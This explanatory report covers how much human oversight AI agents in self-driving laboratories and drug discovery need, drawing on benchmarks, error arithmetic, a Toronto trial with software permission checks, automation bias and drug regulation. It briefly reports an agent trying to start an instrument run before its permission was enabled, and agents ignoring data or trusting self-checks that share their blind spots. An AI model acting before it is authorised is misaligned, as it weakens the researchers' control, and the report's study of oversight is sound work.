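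Zhang (2026), in *AI智能体自主完成湿实验室闭环测试*, a report for China's *Science and Technology Daily*, describes an earlier error in a search for molecules that recognise myoglobin, a protein found in muscle. The system took a molecule to be an improvement, but controls then showed that the molecule didn't recognise myoglobin. The system changed its design rules, and the next round gave better results.

One possible control is to repeat the test without the myoglobin. If the signal stays the same, the molecule is probably sticking to something else. The instrument may be working perfectly, and measuring the same signal more precisely wouldn't help. Zhang leaves open whether the agent or a person decided to add the controls. This matters because an agent that checks its own best result unprompted needs much less oversight than one that has to be told to.

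Google's prototype also guards against robot errors with software called VERID, which keeps a running digital copy of the workbench, including the volume in each well and the supply of pipette tips. Before sending a command, VERID checks for collisions, mismatched containers and attempts to draw up air. It would have a decent chance of preventing the pipette failure described above, but checks of this kind can't show whether a molecule recognises myoglobin. Zhang reports that people still review the molecular sequences, check the protocols and supervise the robots.

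Some evidence suggests that as models improve, their main problem becomes answering before they have enough evidence. *ChemDeduce* (2026) asked AI models to identify an unknown chemical by requesting simulated experiments. On average, 37.3% of wrong answers came from misreading the evidence and 42.5% from answering too early. Misreading was more common among weaker models and accounted for 58% of Kimi K3's errors. Stronger models, such as GPT-5.6 Sol, mostly erred by answering too early. They weren't rushing to meet a known limit, since they hadn't been told exactly how many rounds they had.

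These percentages are shares of the errors, so they don't show how often each model was wrong. Still, a premature answer is hard for a supervisor to catch. Every experiment behind it may be real and every reading correct, so the supervisor has to notice that a necessary experiment was never run.

*Crucible* (2026) points to a similar gap. When 14 models worked through chemistry research tasks, their most frequent mistake in analysis was to give the right molecular formula but the wrong isomer, meaning a molecule with the same atoms in a different arrangement. A formula only narrows the possibilities, but the models often picked one as if no others remained.

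### Six campaigns without help

The cases so far are individual mistakes, which can't show how often a whole campaign succeeds. To test this, Wen and Liu (2026), in *Autonomous Science Bench*, gave ten AI agents three attempts at each of six campaigns, with no human help once an attempt had begun.

The agents ordered experiments in batches from a laboratory service. In five campaigns the service returned results that researchers had already measured and published, and in the sixth it returned predictions from a model of the catalysts. The budget never covered more than 11% of the available options. To pass, an agent had to find enough good designs among those it tested and deliver a model that could rank designs the agent had not been allowed to test. This second requirement checked whether the agent had learned anything general.

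| Campaign | Experiments allowed | Passed (of 30) | Most common failure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DNA-cutting enzymes | 384 | 8 | Both parts |
| Cell-free biosensors | 30 | 7 | Too few good designs |
| Catalysts that turn CO₂ into propylene | 60 | 6 | Poor predictions |
| Conditions for a carbon-joining reaction | 192 | 12 | Both parts |
| Catalysts for producing oxygen | 192 | 13 | Poor predictions |
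| Magnetic alloys | 64 | 5 | Both parts |

GPT-6 Astra passed 13 of its 18 attempts (72%) and Claude Opus 5.5 passed 12 (67%). GPT-5.6 Terra passed eight, Meta's Muse Wonder seven and GPT-5.6 Luna five. The other five agents passed only six between them. Even the top two agents were uneven across campaigns. GPT-6 Astra passed all three attempts on only three of the campaigns, and Opus 5.5 failed every attempt on the biosensors.

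All 180 attempts ran to the end and delivered a model in the right format, but 129 of them failed. Anyone who checked only whether the campaign had finished would have missed these failures. Some would have looked quite good even on closer inspection. In one attempt at the enzyme campaign, Claude Sonnet 5.5 found 195 good designs when it needed 190, but most were near-copies of one another, and they came from 142 families instead of the required 175. The good alloy designs lie in two separate regions, and nine of the 30 attempts never reached the second.

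A failure here means that an agent missed a threshold, not that it announced a false discovery. An agent that found 180 good enzymes failed the test without misleading anyone. The thresholds are also demanding. The search method from the published study behind the propylene campaign reached only 57% of the required score for finding good designs when Wen and Liu ran it.

In other ways the test is easier than working in a real laboratory. People had already chosen the objective and the options, the data were already recorded, so no new spills or mix-ups could occur, and a model may have seen some of the published results in training. Wen and Liu estimate that an expert would need 8 to 12 hours for each campaign, but that estimate doesn't cover how often an expert would pass, which is important for judging the 72%.

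### Small errors that keep going

A research campaign is a chain of decisions, so an early mistake can spoil good work later. Mukherjee (2026), in *An AI agent made a tiny drug R&D mistake*, describes a chemistry agent that made a small error while checking whether a molecule had a known side effect on the liver or bile system, then continued working from that error. Mukherjee is concerned about what happens when a wrong answer becomes the basis for the next decision.

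The two possible wrong answers to a question like that one have different consequences. A false "no" would send a risky molecule on to more expensive tests, which might well catch the problem. A false "yes" could remove a good molecule from the project, and that error is likely to last longer because researchers seldom go back to test something they have dropped.

Wrong inputs are a common cause of failure. A tool given the wrong molecule will often return a correct answer for that molecule, which doesn't help with the original question. On one benchmark in *DrugCoding* (2026), OpenAI's coding agent Codex failed 1,040 drug discovery evaluations, and in 611 of these the only fault was in the inputs it gave to its tools. Anthropic's Claude Code failed 1,133, including 590 where the inputs were the only fault.

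*OSWorld-Science* (2026) describes an error that an AI agent's own checks missed. The agent, running Claude Opus 5, had to work out the structure of a molecule. It got the atoms and bonds right but reversed one stereocentre, a point where the same atoms can take either of two mirror-image arrangements. It then converted the structure into other formats, and every conversion repeated the mistake. The agent checked its work by converting its answer back and forth and recalculating the formula, but the results all agreed because they came from the same wrong structure. In a successful run of about the same length, the same model checked its data against the source's table and footnotes.

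A simple calculation shows why long campaigns are vulnerable. If every decision has the same chance of an undetected error, and the errors are independent,

chance of a clean run = (1 − error rate)^(number of decisions)

If a system makes 50 decisions in a run, each with an independent 2% chance of error, the chance that the run has no errors is 0.98^50, or about 36%. If checks catch nine in ten errors, the undetected error rate falls to 0.2% per decision, and the chance of a run with no undetected errors rises to about 90%.

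| Decisions | No checks | Checks catch nine errors in ten |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 82% | 98% |
| 50 | 36% | 90% |
| 200 | 2% | 67% |

The 2% is an illustration, and real rates vary widely with the task. *Can Language Models Build Molecules in Three Dimensions?* (2026) gave models 300 molecules to build. GPT-6 Astra got 85% right and Claude Opus 5.5 got 63.7%. This task is harder than most decisions in a campaign.

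Claude Opus 5 built 80 molecules wrongly and gave no answer for 25, while the newer Opus 5.5 answered every time and got 109 wrong. Their success rates were almost the same, but a wrong answer is harder to notice than a missing one and can go straight into the next step.

### Where the calculation breaks down

Laboratory errors cluster. A contaminated stock solution affects every mixture that contains it, and a model that gets a reaction wrong will probably keep getting it wrong. If the average error rate stays at 2%, clustering makes clean runs more common than the 36% expected with independent errors, but the bad runs contain more errors. In the extreme case, a single fault spoils either all 50 decisions in a run or none of them, so 98% of runs are clean and the other 2% are worthless.

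The assumption that a check catches nine errors in ten is more dangerous, because it is plausible only if the checker doesn't share the blind spots of whoever made the error. The Opus 5 agent's check of its own structure could not have found the reversed stereocentre. Suppose half of all errors come from shared blind spots and are never caught, while the checker catches nine in ten of the rest. The undetected error rate is then 1.1%, and the chance of a clean run of 50 decisions is about 58% rather than 90%. A second copy of the same model may therefore add much less safety than its score on a list of ordinary errors suggests.

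Some errors are also more serious than others. *Mozi* (2026), which describes a system for controlling drug discovery agents, gives the example of an agent that starts with a protein variant unrelated to the disease. Even if every later calculation were correct, the results would be useless. By contrast, one bad yield measurement among hundreds may hardly matter.

A closed loop can also correct itself, which the calculation leaves out. If a faulty reading makes a poor recipe look excellent, the software will tend to try similar recipes, and their disappointing results will lower its estimate of the first one. Google's system recovered from its false lead in the following round. This works only if the agent learns from its failures, and *SMDD-Bench* (2026) found that leading language models often don't. When a drug candidate broke one of the rules, the models kept testing close variants with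 the same flaw. Sometimes they proposed a molecule they had already tested and rejected.

### People make mistakes too

These systems should be compared with real human scientists, who also make mistakes. In 2022, King and colleagues reported that they had used Eve to retest claims from 74 papers on breast cancer cells and could reproduce the results of only 22. A failed repeat doesn't prove that the original was wrong, since cells and conditions differ between laboratories. But human scientists clearly publish many results that are hard to reproduce, even with reviewers and editors.

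Robots also make it easier to investigate what went wrong, because they can keep records that few human chemists match. MAGI's developers record every visible message, tool request and result. Google's prototype keeps video of the robots at work. A-Lab's team could re-examine its 40 successes years later because it still had the X-ray patterns. In its recent work on reaction temperatures, the laboratory also stored leftover powder in labelled vials so that somebody could measure it again.

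Repeating an experiment is also easy once the robots have the recipe. Repeats are very good at exposing random errors, as the four copies of each mixture did at Ginkgo, but they don't expose an error that is the same every time. A-Lab, for example, could have baked the same powder a hundred times and got the same ambiguous pattern.

Nobody seems to have published a study that would show whether autonomous systems are more reliable than people. In such a study, people and an autonomous system would run the same campaign, and an independent laboratory would repeat both sets of findings. A-Lab's 36 out of 40 and Eve's 22 out of 74 aren't comparable, because A-Lab's own team reread its existing data, whereas Eve's operators ran new experiments to test other people's claims.

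An automated laboratory could have a lower error rate than a conventional one and still make more errors, because it makes more claims. Suppose a conventional laboratory makes 20 claims a year and 10% are wrong, while an automated one makes 1,000 and 5% are wrong. The automated laboratory would produce 50 false claims a year, compared with two from the conventional one. Errors can also take much longer to correct than to make. A-Lab's experiments took 17 days, but the correction took more than two years.

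## How much supervision does a closed loop need?

A person could catch some of these errors by approving every experiment, but the work would then stop whenever that person was asleep or in a meeting. Most experiments in a campaign are also cheap enough that a mistake in one hardly matters, whereas a mistake in the campaign's objective or in a published claim can waste months or years. The right amount of supervision therefore depends on the decision, and a short calculation can help set it.

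### When is a check worth its cost?

Let p be the chance that something is wrong, q the chance that a check would catch the error, L the loss that catching it would avoid, and c the cost of the check. The check is worth making when

p × q × L > c

Here are two invented examples, both with p = 0.05 and q = 0.8.

If a wrong reading from a $20 measurement would waste only that $20, repeating the measurement is worth 0.05 × 0.8 × $20 = $0.80. The repeat costs another $20, so the laboratory shouldn't do it.

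Suppose a compound is about to go into a $500,000 animal study, and an error would waste the whole study. A check is then worth 0.05 × 0.8 × $500,000 = $20,000. A chemist could spend several days confirming that the vial contains the right compound, and the check would still pay for itself.

L is often the hardest number to estimate. A wrong reading costs far more than $20 if the software uses it to choose later experiments. With the same p and q, a $20 repeat pays for itself once L passes $500, the price of 25 pointless experiments. A wrong reading could easily lead to that many early in a campaign, when the model has little other data. Ginkgo's four copies of every mixture therefore seem less extravagant.

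The value of q depends on the kind of error. For a repeated measurement, q is high for random errors and close to zero for errors that recur every time. Each extra check is also worth less than the one before. Once a compound has passed the check above, the chance that something is still wrong with it is only about 1%, so a second check of the same quality is worth about $4,000, and it may be worth nothing if it misses the same errors as the first.

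A laboratory rarely knows p either, but it can estimate p by thoroughly checking a random sample of decisions. This may be worthwhile even when checking every decision isn't. The cost c should include the delay and any sound work that the check wrongly rejects.

With rough guesses for these numbers, the main decisions in a campaign come out something like this:

| Decision | What a mistake can cost | Reasonable supervision |
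| --- | --- | --- |
| Choosing the question | The whole campaign | A person decides, with suggestions from AI |
| Setting the limits | The budget, the equipment or someone's safety | A person approves them once per campaign |
| Approving a single experiment | Usually one sample and some instrument time | Software checks; a person only if the experiment is dangerous or expensive |
| Interpreting results | Later experiments that follow a false lead | Controls along the way; a person reviews surprises and the main result |
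| Announcing a finding | Other people's time and money | A person, after a test by a different method or laboratory |
| Acting on the finding | Large sums or patients' health | A person approves each time |

### Choosing the question

A poor question wastes every experiment that follows, so choosing the question is worth a lot of a person's time. Hysmith, Foadian and colleagues write in *The future of self-driving laboratories* (2024) that running experiments orders of magnitude faster hasn't been enough to speed up materials discovery, and they strongly emphasize defining the target.

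Could AI make this choice instead? Researchers call the skill "research taste", and several teams tried to measure it in 2026.

In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked AI models to pick the better of two research proposals. A language model had written all the proposals, which were about AI safety. Experienced researchers scored the proposals, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The team kept only the preferences that researchers marked as strongly confident and pairs whose scores differed by at least two points on a five-point scale, which left 92 pairs. Claude Fable 5, the best model, agreed with the researchers' preferences 60% of the time. The team estimates that another researcher would have agreed 77% of the time.

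With 92 pairs, random guessing would score between 40% and 60% about 19 times in 20, so even the best model did barely better than guessing. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, despite being among the strongest models on general tests of AI agents.

These results cover only AI safety proposals, and a model that lacks taste in AI safety might still have it in chemistry. The "correct" answers are also people's preferences, and nobody carried out the proposals to see which worked. People found the task hard too. Before the discussions, the estimated agreement between researchers was only 53%, and some disagreements arose because one researcher had misread a proposal. A reader of the *TASTE* announcement on the forum LessWrong objected that neither the people nor the models had the resources to form a considered opinion. Baig and colleagues think future models could close the gap,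 since Fable 5 reached 69% on pairs of proposals that answered different questions.

*IdeaTaste* (2026) compared more than 90,000 AI-written research proposals with what people published in the same four research areas in 2026. Six language models wrote the proposals after reading the literature up to 2025. The models covered the same tasks and methods as the human researchers but rarely arrived at the same concrete approaches. Experts who didn't know which proposals came from AI gave the lowest ratings to ideas that no human paper shared, which suggests that the mismatch wasn't mainly due to good ideas that people had missed.

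The experts found that AI and human work differed least in presentation and most in expected success. This makes a supervisor's job harder, because a weak proposal can read almost as well as a strong one.

AI does much better once someone has chosen the question. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) gave models eight machine learning problems, such as choosing training data for a language model. The models could only propose experiments and interpret the results, while a separate coding agent ran the experiments. Twenty-four human experts worked under the same conditions, and the best human attempt at each problem served as the baseline. Claude Opus 5.5 matched the baseline score with less than half the computing time (a factor of 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37) and cost about a thirtieth as much per attempt.

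In *TasteVal*, people picked the problems and the measure of success, and Jaffe and Sherburn deliberately chose tasks that give quick feedback and are easy to verify. The same is largely true of many optimisation campaigns in self-driving laboratories, where a robot measures a yield within hours, but not of deciding which disease to study.

Models might still help weed out bad plans. Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected 1,099 real research proposals to test whether language models can tell if a method is sound before anyone spends time or computing power on it. They warn that without such a filter, autonomous agents may carry out flawed methods on a larger scale.

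### Setting the limits and approving experiments

The Toronto agent in *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap*, a paper of November 2026, works under one approval per campaign. It chooses which samples to measure with an instrument that separates a mixture and identifies the molecules in it by their mass. The arrangement works like this:

1. The researcher explains what the campaign is for. The agent drafts its limits, including the objective, the metric, the instrument method, the number of injections and the wells it may use.
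2. The researcher approves the limits once, and separately switches on the agent's permission to act.
3. The agent picks a well and requests a measurement. Software on the laboratory server compares the request with the limits, checks that nobody has pressed the emergency stop and confirms that the sample exists.
4. Software on the instrument's own computer checks that the method is on an approved list, that nobody else is using the instrument and that the queue has room. If any check fails, the agent gets an error message with the reason.
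5. The instrument measures the sample. A background program notices the new result, updates the records and wakes the agent, which interprets the result and picks another well.

The agent can reach the instrument only through these checks. The researcher can withdraw permission at any time or press the emergency stop, which blocks further requests until a person releases it.

The group tried this on a reaction that makes an organic dye. The plate had 28 wells, with six oxidant systems (the chemicals that drive the reaction) at four strengths each, plus four controls. The agent proposed the conditions, chemists reviewed them, and people prepared the plate.

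During the trial, the agent made 465 tool calls, and the software refused or deferred 12 of them. Once, the agent tried to start an injection before the researcher had enabled its permission to do so. The software refused, and the agent posted the request in the project's chat room for the researcher to see. The other refusals had routine causes, such as a repeated request, a well already in the queue or a clash with another user. The longest stretch without a message from the researcher lasted 8 hours 27 minutes, during which the agent submitted 13 wells and analysed 16 results.

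A person approving every request would have had to read 465 of them to find a dozen bad ones. Software made the same checks using almost no resources, and it is better than people at detecting that a well is already in a queue.

Checks also supported the agent's interpretation of the results. It concluded that potassium permanganate produced far more dye than the other oxidants, and it flagged two wells where the sample transfer had probably failed. Chemists confirmed these failures, and three of them agreed with the agent's identification of the dye. The group made a pure sample of the dye, which gave the same signals.

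The choice of metric mattered a lot. Two of the oxidant systems used up nearly all of the starting material but made little dye. If the researcher had approved "starting material used up" as the metric, the agent could have recommended a poor recipe without breaking any rules. Spending time on the limits is worthwhile because none of the later checks would catch this kind of mistake.

### What the Toronto trial leaves open

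The researcher had told the agent to measure every well, so the trial couldn't show how good the agent is at choosing which ones to measure. To test that, the group replayed the stored results through a simulated instrument, which returned a well's measurement only when the agent, running on Claude Opus 5, requested it.

The agent typically found the best condition at about its seventh injection, compared with an average of 14.5 for a random order, which saved nearly two hours of instrument time. It found the best condition in two of three campaigns when limited to four injections, and in every campaign when allowed eight or more. Random order is a weak baseline, though, and the group didn't compare the agent with a Bayesian optimiser.

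The injection limit also affected how the agent searched. When it had enough injections for all 28 wells, it worked through the plate in sequence and didn't reach the best condition until its 21st injection. The group ran this version only once, so the result may have been chance. But if it holds up, a person who approves a high injection limit as a precaution may get a slower search.

The most revealing problem involved the researcher, who decided about 20 minutes after approving the campaign to measure every well, and raised the limit from 20 injections to 30. The interface had no way to amend an approved campaign, so the change went directly into the campaign record, outside the approval process. It did no harm, and the campaign used only 20 injections. But researchers often change their minds, and if an approved limit is hard to change properly, they will bypass approval. The software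 will then enforce limits that nobody has formally reviewed.

The trial covered one known reaction on one instrument and tested each condition in a single well. Potassium permanganate probably does produce the most dye of the oxidants tested, since the next best produced about 8% as much. The order of the next three is much less certain, because they differed by less than the measurement error. Nobody used the emergency stop. The software doesn't judge whether an experiment is chemically dangerous, so people still have to do that before they approve the limits.

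Another approach is to let the model decide when to ask. According to OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, the model fills in routine gaps by itself but waits for a person's answer on consequential decisions. This could prevent many interruptions, but the model has to judge which decisions are consequential, and an agent that fails to identify a solvent as explosive won't ask about it. Fixed limits are cruder, but they don't depend on the agent recognising gaps in its knowledge.

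### Why interpretation needs more supervision in some fields

In *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2026) write that in mathematics and in the search for better computer programs, checking a candidate costs almost nothing and is often instant. AI can therefore generate huge numbers of candidates and keep the ones that pass. They contrast this with biomedicine, where each test is slow, costly and only partly informative.

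For a proof checker, the rule's c is close to zero and its q is close to one. If software can verify every step of a proof, nobody needs to supervise how an agent found it. A person still has to read the theorem, because a correct proof of the wrong statement is useless, but reading it is usually a small part of the work.

Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 hypotheses, of which 100 are true. A partly informative biological assay might give a positive result for 80% of the true ones and 10% of the false ones. That makes 80 true positives and 90 false positives, so a hypothesis that passes is still more likely to be false than true.

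Now suppose the laboratory runs a second, independent assay of the same quality on those 170 positives. This removes most of the false hypotheses but also 16 true ones, leaving 64 true and 9 false, so about 88% of the remaining hypotheses are true. It takes only 170 extra tests, because the laboratory doesn't retest the 830 hypotheses that failed the first assay. More testing can't determine how many true hypotheses to give up for a cleaner list, because that judgement depends on what the list is for.

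When tests are this slow and weak, a person's time is often better spent before the experiment than after it. Reading a plan takes an hour, while growing cells to test a bad plan may take weeks. Fang and colleagues describe a possible division of labour in which AI keeps checking hypotheses against the results as they accumulate, and scientists choose which experiments to pursue.

Software can also decide when an expensive test is worthwhile. In *Compressing the Validation Bottleneck*, Hur and Lee (2026) describe a laboratory they are building for 3D-printed metals. A quick hardness test can predict how much pulling force a metal will withstand, which takes longer to measure directly. Their agent would accept the prediction when its uncertainty is low and order the direct measurement when it is high. This applies the rule with the model's uncertainty in place of p. It can fail when the model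 assigns low uncertainty to a wrong prediction. Hur and Lee note that hidden pores can make a metal break early and that a hardness test can't detect them, so the agent needs a way to identify confident predictions that may be wrong. They have not yet reported results.

They also cite a test that any supervisor could use. In 2025, Gupta and colleagues replaced real experimental results with randomly shuffled ones and found that some agents' choices of what to test next didn't change, which meant those agents were ignoring the data. Newer models may well do better, but the test is cheap to run on old data before anyone gives an agent a budget.

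### Announcing a finding and acting on it

An error inside a campaign mostly harms the laboratory that made it. If the laboratory publishes the error, other groups may spend months building on it, and critics may spend months working out what is wrong with it, as they did with A-Lab's claims of novelty. The laboratory pays for checks before publication, but much of the loss from a missed error falls on others, so a laboratory that counts only its own losses will check too little. This is a good reason for journals and funders to require checks that a laboratory wouldn't choose for itself.

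The most useful check at this stage is usually one that could fail for a different reason from the original experiment. For example, the Toronto group's pure sample of the dye tested the agent's identification directly, whereas another agent reading the same signals might have made the same mistake. For a claim that something is new, the equivalent is a literature search by someone who wants to find an earlier paper.

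Hysmith and colleagues also leave people to decide which findings are worth contributing to the research community. This job grows as laboratories produce more results, since even true results may not deserve attention.

The largest losses often come from acting on a finding. In the animal study example, a check should cost at most $20,000 if the only risk is a wasted study. If the next step is to give the compound to people, L includes harm to their health, and any price put on that harm is open to dispute. It is more practical to require a person's approval without calculating a price. Drug and safety laws already require many such approvals.

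The same calculation applies to dropping a compound. Suppose a good candidate is worth $5 million to a company, and an agent's wrong answer would remove it from the project. With p = 0.05 and q = 0.8, checking before dropping it is worth $200,000. Laboratories are probably more careful about which compounds they advance than about which they drop, because a failed study is embarrassing but no one notices when a good drug is discarded.

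### Who wants people in the loop?

In a 2025 *Nature Catalysis* article about people's role in self-driving laboratories, Christoph Scheurer and Karsten Reuter argued against full automation as the goal. They want people to stay in the loop and make decisions throughout a campaign, especially for problems that matter to industry. This makes sense in catalysis, where a catalyst that works in a small, quick test may fail in a real reactor, so researchers often need to change what they are measuring halfway through.

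King would have people set priorities and judge what results mean, but only for now. He thinks people are still better at taking moral responsibility and at finding questions that are "important rather than merely tractable". He also warns that AI scientists could automate error and connect their reasoning directly to dangerous physical actions. Yet he wants machines capable of Nobel-quality discoveries by 2050 and thinks progress is ahead of schedule.

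Hur and Lee write that in today's self-driving laboratories, a person still judges whether a proposed experiment is feasible, useful and informative. They want the agent to make this judgment instead, mainly for speed, since a loop that waits for a person can't run faster than the person.

These positions conflict less than they seem to. Hur and Lee write about single experiments, and King mostly about choosing questions and interpreting the answers, so a laboratory could follow both. Scheurer and Reuter, who want people to keep intervening during a campaign, do disagree with Hur and Lee. Who is right probably depends on how often the campaign's objective or its list of options needs to change. Frequent interventions add little when the objective is fixed and the instrument is reliable, but taking people out of the loop sets the campaign back when they keep learning that they are measuring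 the wrong thing.

The evidence on experiment selection favours Hur and Lee more than it did a year ago. Jaffe and Sherburn estimate that the best models' efficiency at choosing experiments, relative to human experts, has doubled about every three months since December 2025. A division of labour based on what models could do in 2025 may therefore be out of date. Jaffe and Sherburn also measure the quality of the final result regardless of computing time, which has improved much more slowly, doubling about every 15 months.

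There is also evidence against leaving models to work alone. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that six models, including the two strongest, tried real tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI, and none met its standard for an employee. Those tasks weren't laboratory experiments, but if a model falls short at office work, it would be risky to let it interpret a drug trial alone.

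### Do supervisors stay attentive?

All of this assumes that reviewers actually check what they are supposed to. Someone who has approved 200 sound plans in a row is likely to read the next one less carefully. In the animal study example, if the reviewer's attention slips and q falls from 0.8 to 0.2, the value of the review falls from $20,000 to $5,000. The review still takes time, and everyone still believes a person has checked the compound.

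Direct evidence from self-driving laboratories is hard to find, but medicine offers a related case. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to assess breast X-rays with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system, some of them deliberately wrong. The least experienced readers were right about 80% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced were right 82% and 46% of the time. Even they accepted many wrong suggestions on X-rays that they would probably have assessed correctly alone.

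Skills may also fade. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find growths in the bowel. In examinations without AI, the share of patients in whom doctors found at least one precancerous growth fell from 28% before the AI was introduced to 22% afterwards. The drop is large enough to worry about, though the study wasn't a randomised trial, so something else may have changed at the same time.

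A chemist who only reads an agent's reports could lose skills in a similar way, and a student might never learn them. Hysmith and colleagues point out that experienced scientists also teach younger ones by designing experiments with them. If agents take over designing routine experiments, laboratories will need another way to train the people who are meant to catch the agents' mistakes.

Asking for fewer approvals probably helps. Somebody who reviews one set of limits a week can read it properly, which is another argument for the Toronto design. A laboratory can also measure q by mixing a few deliberately flawed plans in with the real ones and counting how many the reviewers catch, as long as it makes sure the robots never run the flawed ones. Scientists could run some experiments by hand to stay in practice. This would take some resources, but without practice a supervisor may lose the ability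 to tell when a result looks odd.

### Can better displays help?

An autonomous system can write papers faster than a person can review them. Starting in February 2026, a program called FARS ran for more than 417 hours, or about two and a half weeks, and wrote over 166 research papers. If a careful review takes four hours, one person would need more than 16 working weeks to review 166 papers.

*AI Scientist Mission Control (AIMC)* (Pal and Mueller, 2026) presents a display for supervising this kind of output, using 103 of the FARS papers. The display maps the papers by topic and shows their review scores, how unusual they are, and which weaknesses reviewers keep finding. A supervisor can use it to spot a fault spreading across many papers, which would be hard to notice by reading them one at a time. Weak comparisons with existing methods, missing related work and poor statistics were especially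 common in the low-scoring papers.

The display is meant to direct people's attention, and Pal and Mueller say it doesn't validate claims or replace expert review. Its main weakness is that the review scores come from another automated system, PaperReview.ai. Pal and Mueller acknowledge that automated reviewers may reproduce the errors of the systems they review. If PaperReview.ai and FARS miss the same serious flaw, the paper containing it will get a decent score and appear on the map as not needing human review. The scores also do little to distinguish most of the papers, since about three-quarters scored between 5 and 6.

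A supervisor using such a display should therefore read some papers chosen at random as well as the ones it highlights. If the random papers contain serious errors about as often as the highlighted ones, the display isn't helping much. Pal and Mueller demonstrate AIMC with a case study, which can't show whether people catch more errors with it. A fair test would give two groups of scientists the same papers, some with known errors, and the same amount of time, but let only one group use the display.

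## What oversight do drug and safety rules require?

A laboratory can decide most of these checks for itself, but drug and safety law requires particular people to approve, supervise or take responsibility for certain work, however good the software is. Most of these duties are older than modern AI and don't mention it. Regulators have since written documents specifically about AI in drug development, but all of them are either advisory or unfinished.

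| Rule | What it covers | Status in early December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| US and EU clinical trial regulations | Ethics review, consent and the conduct of trials | Binding |
| US framework for judging AI models | AI that produces evidence about a drug | Draft since January 2025; advisory |
| Joint US and EU principles | AI evidence at every stage after discovery | Published January 2026; advisory |
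| EU manufacturing annex on AI | AI in medicine factories | Draft; publication expected in early 2027 |
| EU AI Act | AI in general, with an exemption for research | Binding, with duties starting in stages |
| EU Biotech Act | Includes AI in trials and biosecurity | Proposal; still under negotiation in June 2026 |

### How the FDA would judge an AI model

Some of the evidence that companies submit to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) now comes from AI. The FDA's *Artificial Intelligence for Drug Development* counts more than 500 submissions with AI components between 2016 and 2023. Its *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025) proposes seven steps for deciding whether to trust a model for one stated purpose.

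The draft's main example is an imaginary Drug A, which can cause a life-threatening reaction. In earlier trials, every participant stayed in hospital for 24 hours after a dose. The company now wants to use a model to predict which participants are at low risk, so they can go home.

1. **State the question.** Which participants are at low risk and don't need to stay in hospital?
2. **Define the context of use**, meaning the model's role and how far the decision depends on it. Here the model sorts participants by risk, and nothing else determines who goes home.
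3. **Assess the risk.** The company rates the model's influence on the decision and the consequence of a wrong decision. Both are high for Drug A, so the model counts as high-risk.
4. **Plan the tests.** The company describes the model and its training data, and explains how it will measure performance on separate data. The higher the risk, the stricter the tests.
5. **Carry out the plan.**
6. **Report the results**, including any departures from the plan.
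7. **Decide whether the model is good enough for this use.** If it isn't, the company can add other evidence, test more thoroughly, add safeguards, change the model or drop the idea.

The FDA's example stops at step 3, but a hypothetical case shows why step 4 matters. Suppose 50 of 1,000 participants would have the reaction. A model that sent everyone home would be right 95% of the time but would miss all 50 people it was meant to protect. A better measure is the share of those 50 that the model catches. If it catches 48, that share is 96%. But with so few cases, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 86% to 99%, so the model might miss as many as one in seven.

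The company could reduce the model's influence by having a doctor examine each participant before discharge. The FDA would then expect the company to test the doctor and the model together. This is sensible because the radiologists in the mammography study often accepted wrong suggestions.

The FDA still hasn't finalised the draft, almost two years after publishing it. Even the final version would be advisory, so a company could use another method that satisfied the law. Bilodeau (2026), in *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?*, reports that the agency's chief AI officer and the commissioner who championed AI have left, and that it is unclear who leads its AI work. Under a September 2026 executive order, the FDA (2026) now calls AI "super intelligence", so newer documents may use that term.

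### What the framework leaves out

The draft excludes drug discovery, so neither Eve's search for malaria drugs nor an agent that designs molecules and sends them to robots for testing would need a credibility assessment. It also excludes AI that only makes a company more efficient, such as a program that helps write the application.

This exclusion is reasonable because a candidate must pass the same safety tests however it was discovered. But it means that nobody outside the company checks which candidates its software discards.

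The requirements change when a laboratory produces safety data for a regulator. US rules on good laboratory practice, which cover animal safety studies among others, require each study to have a director, a named scientist who takes overall responsibility and must sign every change to the approved protocol. If software redesigned the study after each result, the director would have to sign each time. A protocol that set out in advance how the software may choose each next step could probably avoid this, much as the Toronto researcher approved a whole campaign at once.

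The principles that the FDA and the European Medicines Agency (EMA) issued together in January 2026 also leave out discovery. EMA's *Guiding principles of good AI practice in drug development* (2026) lists ten, each a sentence or two long. As in the FDA's framework, companies should define the context of use, match testing and oversight to the risk, and assess how people and AI perform together. They should also keep traceable records of their data, involve experts in both AI and the subject, monitor models after deployment, and explain the models' limits in plain language.

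The first of the FDA and EMA's ten principles for AI in drug development is that AI should be "human-centric by design", but none of the ten requires a person to approve anything. Bleifer (2026), in *FDA and EMA Provide Guiding Principles for AI in Drug Development*, describes the principles as a signal of future guidance rather than formal guidance.

### The research exemption in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act, the bloc's general law on AI, doesn't apply to systems developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. The exemption should cover an optimiser that a university writes for its own robots and uses only for research. A general-purpose chatbot doesn't qualify just because a chemist uses it to plan experiments, since its developer built it for many other purposes too. A separate exemption covers research on AI systems before they reach the market, but not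 tests in real-world conditions.

A system that loses the exemption faces the AI Act's strictest requirements, including human oversight, only if the Act classes it as high-risk. *The EMA and FDA publish 10 Key Guiding Principles* (2026), by the law firm Simmons & Simmons, concludes that most uses of AI in a medicine's life cycle won't be classed as high-risk. The exemption lifts only the Act's requirements, so a research laboratory must still follow the laws on chemicals, data protection and clinical trials.

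### Why learning systems are awkward in a medicine factory

Medicine manufacturers follow rules called good manufacturing practice. They show that a procedure reliably gives the right quality, write the procedure down and keep to it. If something has to change, they first work out whether the old evidence still holds.

PIC/S's *Annex 22*, a July 2025 draft from European regulators and an international network of inspectors, applies this approach to AI. In critical uses, which directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity, it would allow only models that stay fixed during use and always give the same output for the same input. That would rule out large language models and models that keep learning. For less critical work, a qualified person would have to make sure a language model's output was suitable.

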